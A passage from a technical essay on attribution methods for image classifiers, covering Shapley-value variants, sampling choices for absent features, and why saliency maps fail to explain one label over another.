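- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each feature's value in the new game is the sum of its values in the two old ones.

The dog example shows why only one division satisfies all four axioms. Its game is the sum of four simpler games, which are worth 1 if the ear is present, 2 if the snout is present, 2 if the ear and snout are both present, and 1 if the snout and grass are both present. In each simpler game, the required regions are interchangeable and the others are dummies, so the first three axioms force an equal split among the required regions. Additivity then gives the ear 1 + 1 = 2, the snout 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the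 grass 0.5. We can break up any game this way, although some of the simpler games may have negative values.

The proof relies heavily on additivity. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) doubt that it should. They quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. Without additivity, we could give dummies zero and divide the total equally among the other features, which would give the ear, snout and grass 2 each. Kumar and colleagues concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model, since every feature with any effect would get the same value. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some models that aren't additive.

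Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. If any feature is absent, its average of zero makes the expected product zero, so only the full set has a nonzero value and every feature gets an equal share. For feature values of 1, 2 and 50, the product is 100 and each feature gets 33.3. Equal shares make some sense because the product needs all three factors. But raising the 1 to 2 would add 100 to the output, while raising the 50 to 51 would add only 2, and the Shapley values don't reflect this difference.

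The uniqueness theorem also takes the value function as given. It shows that there is one way to divide the 6 points once someone has filled in the table of values, but it does not specify how to obtain the 5 for a picture with an ear, a snout and no grass.

### SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME

Lundberg and Lee define v(T) in SHAP as the model's expected output when only the features in T are known. An exact calculation needs v(T) for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. Three regions have 8 subsets, but a picture divided into a 7 by 7 grid of patches has about 563 trillion. At a thousand runs of the network per second, a single heatmap would take about 18,000 years. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

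Averaging over a random sample of orders gives approximate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates them by regression instead. It builds on LIME, a 2016 method that hides random parts of a picture, records the output for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. The inputs to this linear model are ones and zeros that mark which parts are visible, and its weights are the attributions. LIME gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, and the user chooses how quickly that influence falls as the resemblance decreases.

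Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's weighting with one that produces Shapley values. It looks for the numbers φ that minimise

Σ k(T) × [v(T) − Σ φ(j)]²

where the inner sum covers the features in T. For a subset of t features, k(T) is (n − 1) divided by t(n − t) times the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives the empty and the full set infinite weight, which in practice means that the φ must add up to v for the full set. For the dog, the other six subsets all have a weight of 1/3. The Shapley values 2, 3.5 and 0.5 miss the six scores by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the squared errors add up to 7 before weighting. An equal split of 2, 2 and 2 gives 16, and no three numbers with a total of 6 do better than 7. The errors can't disappear because no additive model reproduces the way the ear and snout work together.

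With many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of subsets, in which those with larger weights are drawn more often. It also estimates v, usually by averaging over reference inputs that supply values for the absent features. Both steps introduce error. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) examined a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 reference inputs, the hour of the day got an attribution of −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the whole test set as reference, the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1. The official software warned users who supplied more than 100 references, so many users may have worked with samples of about 100.

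### Superpixels, Owen values and ShapBPT

Image attribution methods usually reduce the number of players by grouping pixels. LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution. If a patch covers both the tip of an ear and part of the fence behind it, the map can't separate their contributions.

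Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, allow a finer division. The players are sorted into groups, and the average includes only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together. If the ear and snout form a group called "dog", the two orders with the grass between them drop out. The average over the other four is still 2, 3.5 and 0.5, but Owen values can differ from Shapley values. If there were an extra 3 points that required all three regions, Shapley values would give each region 1 of them, while Owen values would give 1.5 to the grass and 0.75 each to the ear and snout, because the grass counts as a group of its own.

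The standard SHAP software for images applies this idea repeatedly. It cuts the picture in half, then cuts the halves in half, and so on. When a region splits into parts A and B, the contribution of A is

½ [v(Q ∪ A) − v(Q)] + ½ [v(Q ∪ A ∪ B) − v(Q ∪ B)]

where Q stands for whatever other regions are present. Where the cutting stops, the pixels of a region share its value equally. The number of runs grows about fourfold with every level, so the software spends a fixed budget on the regions that seem to matter most. Its cuts are always straight lines, which means that it may need many of them to isolate a curved ear.

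Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, keep this calculation and change the cuts. They start with single pixels and keep merging the two neighbouring regions for which the following number is smallest:

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

All three quantities refer to the region that the merger would create. The mergers form a tree, which ShapBPT follows from the top down, so it splits the image along colour boundaries. The reasoning is that neighbouring pixels of similar colour probably have similar Shapley values, so dividing a region's value equally among its pixels loses little accuracy.

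Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the straight cuts, LIME and several gradient methods in seven experiments. They measured how well the highest-ranked pixels matched a hand-drawn outline of the object, and how the network's output changed as they added or removed pixels in order of rank. On average ShapBPT did best, and it beat most of the other methods with only 100 runs of the network. But for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, straight cuts did slightly better when pixels were added, and Grad-CAM matched the outlines about as well as ShapBPT.

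A map can match the object's outline well and still be wrong, because the network may have used the background. Rashid and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an artificial model whose output was the share of the object's pixels that remained visible. ShapBPT beat the straight cuts at every budget. This is good evidence that it finds a compact object faster, although objects with clear colour boundaries suit it best. The sharp outlines in its maps come from the picture and would appear even if the network did not respond to them.

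They also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four pictures by how helpful they were for understanding the prediction:

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP with straight cuts | 6% | 3.24 |

Only the lead over straight cuts is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The p-values for the comparisons with Grad-CAM and LIME are 0.079 and 0.092, and Rashid and colleagues describe the study as small and preliminary. The students said they liked the clear, crisp presentation. They could not check whether the maps were faithful to the network, so the study measured which maps they preferred.

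### The least core

A different response is to keep the game and change the rule for dividing the score. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, propose the least core, a concept that game theorists developed in the 1970s. It looks for attributions x that add up to v for the whole picture and give every subset T at least as much as it scores by itself, except for a shortfall ε that is as small as possible:

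x(T) ≥ v(T) − ε for every T

Here x(T) is the sum of the attributions in T. For the ear, snout and grass, no shortfall is needed. The Shapley values satisfy all the conditions, but so do attributions of 1, 5 and 0, so the least core needs another rule to choose between them. In their tests on ordinary photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues chose the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

The Shapley value and the least core can give a region different amounts of credit when it raises the score of a partly hidden picture but lowers the score of the complete one. Suppose each half of a cat scores 3 for "cat" and the whole cat scores 10. A red marker scores 1 alone and adds 1 to either half, but lowers the whole cat's score from 10 to 9. The marker contributes 1, 1 or −1 depending on whether it is added first, second or last, so its Shapley value is the average, 1/3. In the least core, the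 marker must get at least 1 − ε and the two halves together at least 10 − ε. Only 9 points are available, so the smallest possible ε is 1, which leaves the marker with 0.

Nagarajan and colleagues created such a marker by training networks on pictures of dogs, cats and birds, with a red mark on every dog and on 30 per cent of the cats. They then selected cat pictures in which the mark raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when much was visible. For ResNet-50, the patches of the mark had an average Shapley value of 0.220 and an average least-core value of 0.041. For a vision transformer, the averages were 0.419 and −0.221.

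The same pattern appeared in natural photographs. In one picture, adding the fire when most of the stove was already visible lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire still had a Shapley value of 3.60, compared with 0.85 in the least core. In 82.5 per cent of 354 such regions, ResNet-50's Shapley value exceeded the least-core value. In randomly placed control regions, the least core usually gave the higher value. Because the researchers picked the 354 regions for their change of sign, these results don't measure how common the problem is.

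The figure of 3.60 isn't obviously a mistake, because the fire does raise the score when most of the stove is hidden, and Shapley values count those cases by design. A developer would want to know that the effect changes sign, which is visible in Nagarajan and colleagues' plots of the fire's contribution against the score of its surroundings, but not in 3.60 or 0.85. The least core is also hard to compute because it has one condition for every subset. The researchers used a sample of the conditions, so their solutions are approximate.

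### Filling in for absent features

All of these methods need the network's output for images with some features missing, but a network requires a number for every pixel. Someone has to decide what replaces the missing features, and there are three common choices.

With a fixed baseline, absent features take values from one reference input. ShapBPT used grey for ResNet-50, and the least-core experiments on natural photographs used the average colour of ImageNet pictures. The resulting Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline, as Integrated Gradients attributions do. For the two-pixel picture of a black ball on white paper, the two methods give the same attributions with each of the three baselines.

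Marginal sampling replaces the missing features with values from other inputs in the data, regardless of the values of the features that are present, and averages the network's outputs. For a photograph, this means pasting in patches from other photographs. Conditional sampling uses only values that fit the features that are present. If those features show an animal's ear, for example, it requires a model of which surroundings are plausible for that ear.

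Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much depends on this choice. Their model is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores x₂ completely. In the data, however, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time. For the input (1, 1), the outputs and Shapley values are as follows (the fixed baseline is added for comparison):

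| | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features present | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only x₁ present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ present | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The output is 1/2 above its average. Marginal sampling attributes all of this difference to x₁. Conditional sampling attributes half of it to x₂, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, which determines the output. This doesn't contradict the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function rather than the model, and in the conditional game adding x₂ to the empty coalition raises its value.

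### The dispute over sampling

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal sampling on causal grounds. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the features they represent affect each other in the world. To measure the effect of x₂, they set it to a chosen value and let the other inputs vary as usual. Setting x₂ this way gives no information about x₁, so x₁ keeps its usual distribution, as in marginal sampling. Conditional sampling instead uses the value of x₂ to infer likely values of x₁. They conclude that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to base the theory of SHAP on conditional sampling, but that Kernel SHAP is correct because it uses marginal sampling, which Lundberg and Lee intended only as an approximation.

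They also ran tests on linear models, where they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Marginal sampling came much closer to this than conditional sampling did, but in a linear model marginal sampling calculates this same quantity, apart from sampling error. The tests show how far conditional sampling departs from the definition, so they are unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects that definition.

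Merrick and Taly reach a similar conclusion with an example in which the stakes are easier to see. A removal company scores applicants on whether they are male and whether they are good at lifting. One model recommends every man and ignores lifting, and another recommends only men who lift well. In the data, 90 per cent of applicants are male, half are good lifters, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the Shapley values are:

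| Absent features come from | Men-only model: male | Men-only model: lifting | Men-who-lift model: male | Men-who-lift model: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional sampling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal sampling | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| All combinations equally | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With conditional sampling, a model that selects only by sex appears to give equal weight to lifting. Merrick and Taly prove that this can't happen with marginal sampling, which always gives zero to a feature the model ignores. Conditional sampling could also mislead a developer looking for shortcuts in an image classifier. If greyhounds in the training photographs usually stand on grass, the grass could get a high score even if the network ignored it, and the developer might try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

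Marginal sampling can also give surprising results. The model that requires both properties treats them identically, yet lifting gets nine times as much credit as being male. Merrick and Taly count this against the method. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar case, find it reasonable because a value further from the average contributes more to an unusual output. By that reasoning, being male gets less credit here because most applicants are men.

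Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Marginal sampling creates inputs that can't occur. If one column of a table is the product of two others, replacing it with a value from another row breaks that relationship, and the model has to produce an output for a case unlike anything in its training data. A photograph with a snout in one place and pieces of unrelated photographs everywhere else is just as unrealistic. The attributions then depend partly on how the model behaves on inputs nobody intends to give it. Kumar and colleagues cite 2020 work in which researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair.

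Conditional sampling avoids impossible inputs, but it requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, and that model can be wrong. Conditional sampling also makes attributions depend on which features we choose to list. Suppose that features A and B have a value of 1 each on their own and a value of 4 together, so each has a Shapley value of 2. If we list an exact copy of B as a third feature, A's Shapley value rises to 2.33 and B and its copy get 0.83 each, even though the predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two audits of the same model for discrimination could therefore produce different figures if only one included a column that duplicates a sensitive one.

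A common reply is that the two kinds of sampling serve different purposes. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal sampling for explaining the model itself and conditional sampling for explaining the wider system in which it operates, where impossible combinations could cause trouble. On this view, the 1/4 for x₂ correctly measures what x₂ reveals about the output, which may well be what an auditor wants to know if they suspect that a postcode stands in for ethnicity. The reply seems right to me, but it means that a SHAP value is incomplete unless its value function is stated, and it doesn't solve the problem of impossible inputs.

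### Attributions as comparisons with a reference group

Merrick and Taly suggest that users choose the reference inputs themselves. They prove that, when the values for absent features come from a set of reference inputs, the Shapley values are the average of those obtained by comparing the input with each reference separately. An attribution then explains why the output for this input differs from the outputs for a particular group. For example, if a program gives an essay a B+, it makes more sense to compare the essay with those that received an A− than with all essays.

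The choice of comparison group affected the attributions for a model that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which led to rejection. When the applicant was compared with all applications, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00. When the comparison included only accepted applications, they were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor, at 0.10 in the first comparison and 0.11 in the second. The change is modest, but three factors that had seemed irrelevant now played a part in the rejection.

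A badly chosen group can distort the result much more. In a model of high incomes, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 for a person who had none, when the references were random combinations of values. Nearly all of those combinations included capital gains, but over 90 per cent of the people in the data had none. Averages can also hide large effects. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day was the largest factor in more than 60 per cent of the individual comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because positive and negative values cancelled out. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the comparisons or sorting them into clusters.

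Kumar and colleagues accept that people usually want explanations that compare one outcome with another, but doubt that Shapley values provide a useful comparison. The average output may not correspond to any real case. Even with a single reference, a Shapley value mixes the effect of changing one feature with effects that arise only after other features have changed, so it doesn't tell a rejected applicant what to do. Their example is a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 with a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature has a Shapley value of +2. Any change to x from there would lower the output, but someone might take the positive value to mean that a higher x would raise it.

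Choosing a reference group for photographs raises a further difficulty, because a pixel position does not have the same meaning in every image. In a table of loan applications, the income column means the same thing in every row, so one applicant's income can meaningfully be replaced with another's. But if we compared the greyhound with a group of whippets, the patch that covers its ear might contain a whippet's leg in one reference and a sofa in the next. The attribution would then partly reflect where the dogs stood. A user who wanted to know what distinguishes a greyhound from a whippet would need references in which the same parts of the dog line up.

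## Why knowing which pixels matter does not explain the category

Even if every pixel highlighted in a saliency map raised the score for "greyhound" by exactly the amount shown, the map might not explain why the network chose "greyhound" over "whippet". The argument for this is mostly conceptual, with some simple algebra. Experiments are useful mainly for measuring how often the maps for different categories look alike.

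### The husky and the flute

The best-known version of this argument is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin mainly argues that courts and hospitals should use models simple enough for people to understand directly, instead of complex models with a separate method to explain them. She uses saliency maps, one of her examples, to show that an explanation can leave out too much even when both it and the model are correct. She says a map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not what the network does with it.

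Her figure shows two maps for one photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. If the first map explained why the picture might contain a husky, the second would explain equally well why it might contain a flute. Nobody would accept the second explanation. The first seems acceptable because we already know what a husky looks like. When we see a highlighted dog next to the word "husky", we fill in the pointed ears and pale eyes ourselves.

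Rudin gives a reason to expect that saliency maps for different categories will often look alike. The maps tend to highlight edges, and a picture has the same edges whichever category we ask about. The nearly identical guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" fit this explanation, though one figure can't show how common the problem is.

She also complains that papers usually demonstrate a method with maps for the correct label only. Such a demonstration would look just as convincing if the method produced the same map for every category, even for a network that was always wrong. This criticism doesn't apply to Selvaraju and colleagues, who published maps for both the cat and the dog. With a gradient method, a map for a second category requires only one more backward pass, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.

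### Where, what and how

An attribution shows which regions of a picture a network's score for "husky" depends on. It doesn't show what the network recognised in those regions, or how it combined what it recognised into this label rather than another. Someone who asks why the network labelled the picture "husky" may want to know these things too.

Suppose the map highlights the dog's face. One network might respond to the texture of the fur there, and another to the outline of the ears. Both could produce the same map, but the first might also label a fur rug "husky", and the second might label a line drawing "husky". A developer couldn't tell from the map alone which network she had, but she could find out by testing it on pictures that have the texture without the outline, or the reverse.

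*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem with bird species. Heatmaps usually highlight the bird's head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical. Users can only guess whether the colour, the texture, the shape of a body part or the position of the parts decided the label. Similarly, Grad-CAM can highlight the segment of a heart recording where cardiologists look for a known sign of disease, but as *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* points out, this doesn't prove that the algorithm reasons as cardiologists do.

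We can know exactly where in an image the network found its evidence without knowing what it recognised there. This problem hardly arises for tables, where a column such as "income" has a fixed meaning.

### Fact and foil

Philosophers have studied the last of these questions, why this label rather than another, in a more general form. Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks why some causes explain an event and others don't. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. He starts by observing that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If we ask why India had a famine and other countries didn't, the better answer may be that India had failed to build up food reserves. Both questions are about the same famine, but they compare it with different alternatives,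 which Lipton calls foils.

On his account, an explanation of a contrast cites a cause that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains this choice if Oxford had not invited him. Lewis's wish to go somewhere he had good friends was also a cause of his going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he didn't go to Oxford, because he had good friends there too. Similarly, a dog's long legs may raise a classifier's greyhound score and so get credit in the greyhound map, but if they raise the whippet score just as much, they don't explain the choice between the two.

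Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research on how people explain things to each other for computer scientists. One of his main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other. He imagines a program that classifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Asked why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs would not explain "beetle" instead of "fly", since both have six. The difference between those two in Miller's simplified table is that beetles have two eyes and flies have five.

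A heatmap of the legs could look much the same whether the program had counted six or eight. Miller's program first gives its reason in words. It highlights the legs to support that reason only when the user asks how it determined that there are eight.

Miller also distinguishes finding the causes of a decision from explaining it. In his view, showing someone a chain of causes does not necessarily explain the decision, although the person might work out an explanation from it. He thinks much of the research on explainable AI deals only with finding causes, which is often the easiest part. A saliency map provides even less than a causal chain, since it marks the pixels where the chain starts and leaves out the steps from there to the label.

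Some philosophers disagree that every why-question has a hidden alternative. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that people sometimes ask a plain question out of curiosity, and that a good answer then describes an uninterrupted causal chain. A saliency map would be an even worse answer to such a question, because it leaves out steps in that chain.

Lipton acknowledges that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as a country with a famine and one without. A classifier gives one label to one picture, so someone has to supply the second case, either by altering the picture until the label changes or by finding another picture with the other label. Different choices can lead to different explanations. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates Lipton's condition into a formal logic, adds that citing a difference may not be enough to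 explain a contrast. It proposes requirements that cover what the two cases have in common as well as how they differ.

### Two wheels, two labels

Exact attributions can fail to explain a label. For example, suppose a picture contains two patches, each with a wheel. The score for "bicycle" is 5 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. The score for "unicycle" is 3 if at least one wheel is visible.

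| Wheels visible | Bicycle (A) | Unicycle (B) | A minus B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Either one | 0 | 3 | −3 | Unicycle |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 2 | Bicycle |

For "bicycle", the first wheel we reveal adds 0 and the second adds 5, so each wheel has a Shapley value of 2.5. For "unicycle", the first wheel adds 3 and the second adds 0, so each gets 1.5. Heatmaps are usually scaled so that the highest value gets the brightest colour, which makes these two maps identical, with both wheels fully bright, as in Rudin's figure. The Shapley values here are exact, so the match isn't caused by noise or approximation.

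The maps also don't show that covering either wheel changes the first network's label to "unicycle". In a second network, each visible wheel always adds 2.5 to "bicycle" and 1.5 to "unicycle". This network has the same Shapley values as the first for both classes, but if we cover one wheel, its scores are 2.5 for "bicycle" and 1.5 for "unicycle", so its label is still "bicycle".

Attributing the difference between the two scores doesn't help. In the first network, the first wheel changes the "bicycle" score minus the "unicycle" score by −3 and the next changes it by +5, so each wheel is attributed the average, 1. Each wheel also gets 1 in the second network. A single wheel in the first network favours "unicycle" by three points, even though its attribution suggests that it favours "bicycle" by one. The explanation of the label is that there are two wheels, which is a fact about the combination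 of patches, not about either patch.

Occlusion makes the change of label easier to see. Covering either wheel lowers the bicycle score by 5 and leaves the unicycle score at 3, so the two maps differ. But the unicycle map is zero everywhere, as with the dog's two ears. Each method reduces the table to one number per patch, and each loses different information. Adding one more number, the score for both wheels together minus the sum of their separate scores, would distinguish the two networks. For "bicycle" this is 5 in the first network and 0 in the second. Structured attention graphs keep some of this information by displaying the scores of several combinations of patches.

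### Adding the same function to every class score

The class score has another weakness as a basis for explaining a label. If the greyhound, whippet and bookcase scores rise from 3, 2 and 0 to 13, 12 and 10, the probabilities remain 71, 26 and 4 per cent. In general, we can add any function g(x) of the picture to all the class scores:

exp(S(c) + g) / Σ exp(S(k) + g) = e^g exp(S(c)) / (e^g Σ exp(S(k))) = P(c)

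Adding the same function g of the image to every class score S(c) leaves every picture's label and probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each class score changes from ∇S(c) to ∇S(c) + ∇g. If g is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the gradient map for every category will probably be brightest at that pixel, even though the pixel's effect on the label hasn't changed.

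*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) concludes that class scores and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". The same argument applies to Shapley values of class scores. If we add 4 to both scores in the first network whenever the left wheel is visible, the left wheel's value rises from 2.5 to 6.5 for "bicycle" and from 1.5 to 5.5 for "unicycle", while the right wheel's values stay at 2.5 and 1.5. Both maps make the left wheel look much more important than before, but the network gives the same probabilities for every combination of wheels.

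*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a change to VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet, that left its probabilities the same. After the change, heatmaps based on pre-softmax class scores tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image, whatever the category. Heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

That network had been altered on purpose, but ordinary training doesn't rule out the problem. The training loss usually depends on the classifier's probabilities, which are the same for every g. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) therefore notes that two training runs could produce networks that behave identically around a given picture but have very different score gradients.

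Gradient maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this happens because the class scores also work as a rough model of what pictures in each category look like, so the gradient shows how to make a picture more typical of its category. To test this, they trained networks on small pictures in 100 categories. The gradient maps became clearer with a training penalty meant to improve this model and noisier with one meant to damage it.

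Srinivas and Fleuret then used the gradients of all the networks to find the pixels that mattered least to an ordinary network. The gradients of the network with the improved hidden model did this better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is odd if a network's gradient is supposed to explain that particular network, but it fits the idea that gradients mostly reflect what the objects look like. However, a third penalty, which only kept the gradients small, worked about as well, and Srinivas and Fleuret say they don't know why. The algebra of the added function is certain, but their explanation of why real maps look sensible is a hypothesis with some support from small pictures.

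They advise users to avoid maps based on the gradients of class scores. The obvious alternative is the probability, or its logarithm, whose gradient is

∇log P(c) = ∇S(c) − Σ P(k)∇S(k) = Σ P(k)[∇S(c) − ∇S(k)]

The added function cancels here as well. Each term on the right compares the category with one alternative, and more likely alternatives get more weight. In the toy classifier's greyhound comparisons, whippet gets 88 per cent of the weight and bookcase gets 12 per cent. Simonyan and colleagues avoided the probability because it depends on the other class scores, but we need those scores to explain why a picture got one label rather than another.

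Explaining probabilities instead of class scores also has problems. When the network is almost certain, the gradients of its probabilities are close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate the map. They also show that a tiny ripple in the training loss (minus the logarithm of the correct category's probability) can greatly change its gradient. For example, a ripple of height 0.001 can have a slope of 10 if it repeats quickly enough. The choice between scores and probabilities may matter less for ordinary networks with many categories, since *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the two kinds of attributions become more alike as the number of categories grows.

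### Do maps differ by category?

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that Rudin chose an unfavourable example. Grad-CAM did separate the cat from the dog, so at least one popular method responds to the category.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much a method's map changes with the category it is meant to explain. They took photographs that a network had labelled correctly and computed one map for the label and another for the category with the next highest score. They then measured what share of the top 5 per cent of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. This is a lenient standard, because two random selections of pixels would overlap by only about 5 per cent.

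On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt). On the fourth, DenseNet-201, the result depended on which layer the researchers used. Grad-CAM passed with the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical category, but failed with a later layer, where about 1,050 were active. Whether the maps differ by category can therefore depend on a setting that users rarely think about.

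A high overlap need not be a defect of the method, though Williamson and colleagues treat it as one. The category with the next highest score is often similar to the label, and the evidence for a greyhound may be in the same place as the evidence for a whippet. The identical maps of the two wheels are correct Shapley values. The test measures whether a pair of maps could help someone understand the choice between two labels, and a faithful method could fail it.

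When two categories depend on different parts of a picture, as with a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM can show where the evidence for each one lies. It helps least when both categories depend on the same pixels, which is often when people most want to know why the network chose one over the other.

### Attributing the difference between two categories

A stronger reply is that users should ask directly why the network predicted one category rather than another. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review, describes early attempts to answer this question that required a slow search for every picture. One of them generated an image as ambiguous as possible between the predicted category and the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a faster method, which computes gradients for the question "Why P, rather than Q?" and uses them to weight the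 channels in Grad-CAM.

The simplest contrastive attribution explains the difference between two class scores. Suppose the dog's body adds 2 to both the greyhound and the whippet score, its head adds 1 to greyhound only, and neither affects bookcase:

| Question | Body | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Why greyhound? | 2 | 1 |
| Why greyhound rather than whippet? | 0 | 1 |
| Why greyhound rather than bookcase? | 2 | 1 |

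The ordinary map suggests that the body matters most. The contrast with whippet shows that only the head separates the two breeds, which is the kind of answer that Lipton and Miller ask for. Subtracting the scores also cancels any function added to all of them. This improvement takes little extra work, and with Shapley values it takes only a subtraction, because by the additivity axiom the attributions for the difference are the greyhound values minus the whippet values. Users lose this contrast when they scale each map separately and look only at the colours.

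The user still has to choose the alternative. Miller notes that people often leave it unstated, and that asking why a network chose a category rather than any other amounts to asking for all the causes. The gradient of the log probability is a compromise because it averages over all the alternatives. For the dog, it gives 0.07 to the body and 0.29 to the head, so it mostly reflects the contrast with whippets. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) notes that researchers had often computed gradients from the probability before anyone described the result as a contrastive explanation. According to the review, the method's main contribution is the proof that such maps are weighted contrasts.

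CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, contrasts a category with the three that the network most often confuses with it. It averages the gradients of these three and removes the component in that direction from the category's own gradient. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, but it can discard evidence that subtracting the average would keep. If two channels have gradients of 3 and 1 for greyhound, and 2 and 0 on average for the other breeds, subtraction leaves 1 and 1, while CASE leaves 0 and 1. CASE therefore assigns nothing to the first channel, although increasing it raises the greyhound score more than the average score of the other breeds. Adding the same function to every category's score also changes the CASE result, even though it changes no probability. For example, adding 10 to the second channel's gradient for every category changes the result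 from 0 and 1 to about 0.77 and −0.15.

Evidence that separates two categories isn't always the evidence that most affects the network's confidence. When Williamson and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest, VGG-19's confidence fell by 13.2 percentage points for CASE. It fell by more for LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, two variants of Grad-CAM (15.4 and 14.7 points). On the other three networks, no method did significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues recommend CASE for finding what separates two plausible labels, and other methods for finding the pixels that most affect confidence.

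*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between two class scores to concepts instead of pixels, and reports each concept's effect on each score separately. This distinguishes a concept that supports both categories from one that supports the first and counts against the second. The method therefore addresses both what the network recognised and why it scored one category higher than the other.

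None of this solves the problem of the two wheels. Splitting the attribution of 1 into 2.5 for "bicycle" and 1.5 for "unicycle" correctly shows that each wheel supports both categories on average. It doesn't show that one wheel alone gives the label "unicycle", because the averages are the same for a network in which one wheel alone doesn't give that label. A contrastive attribution gives more information about which features favour one label over another, but it is still a list with one number per feature.

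### Partial explanations and bad reasons

Some defenders would say that this standard is too high, because a ranking of pixels was never meant to be a full explanation. That is fair for the original work, since Simonyan and colleagues only set out to rank pixels. Miller's review also partly supports this defense, since finding causes is part of explaining, and people always select a few causes from many.

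The reply defends the methods but not the way people often describe them, because an incomplete explanation can still mislead people who don't know what is missing. Rudin suggests calling the output of many explanation methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because the word "explanation" implies a description of what the model is actually doing. For example, a saliency map can't by itself support the caption "why this is a greyhound", but we could check the caption "regions that affect the greyhound score".

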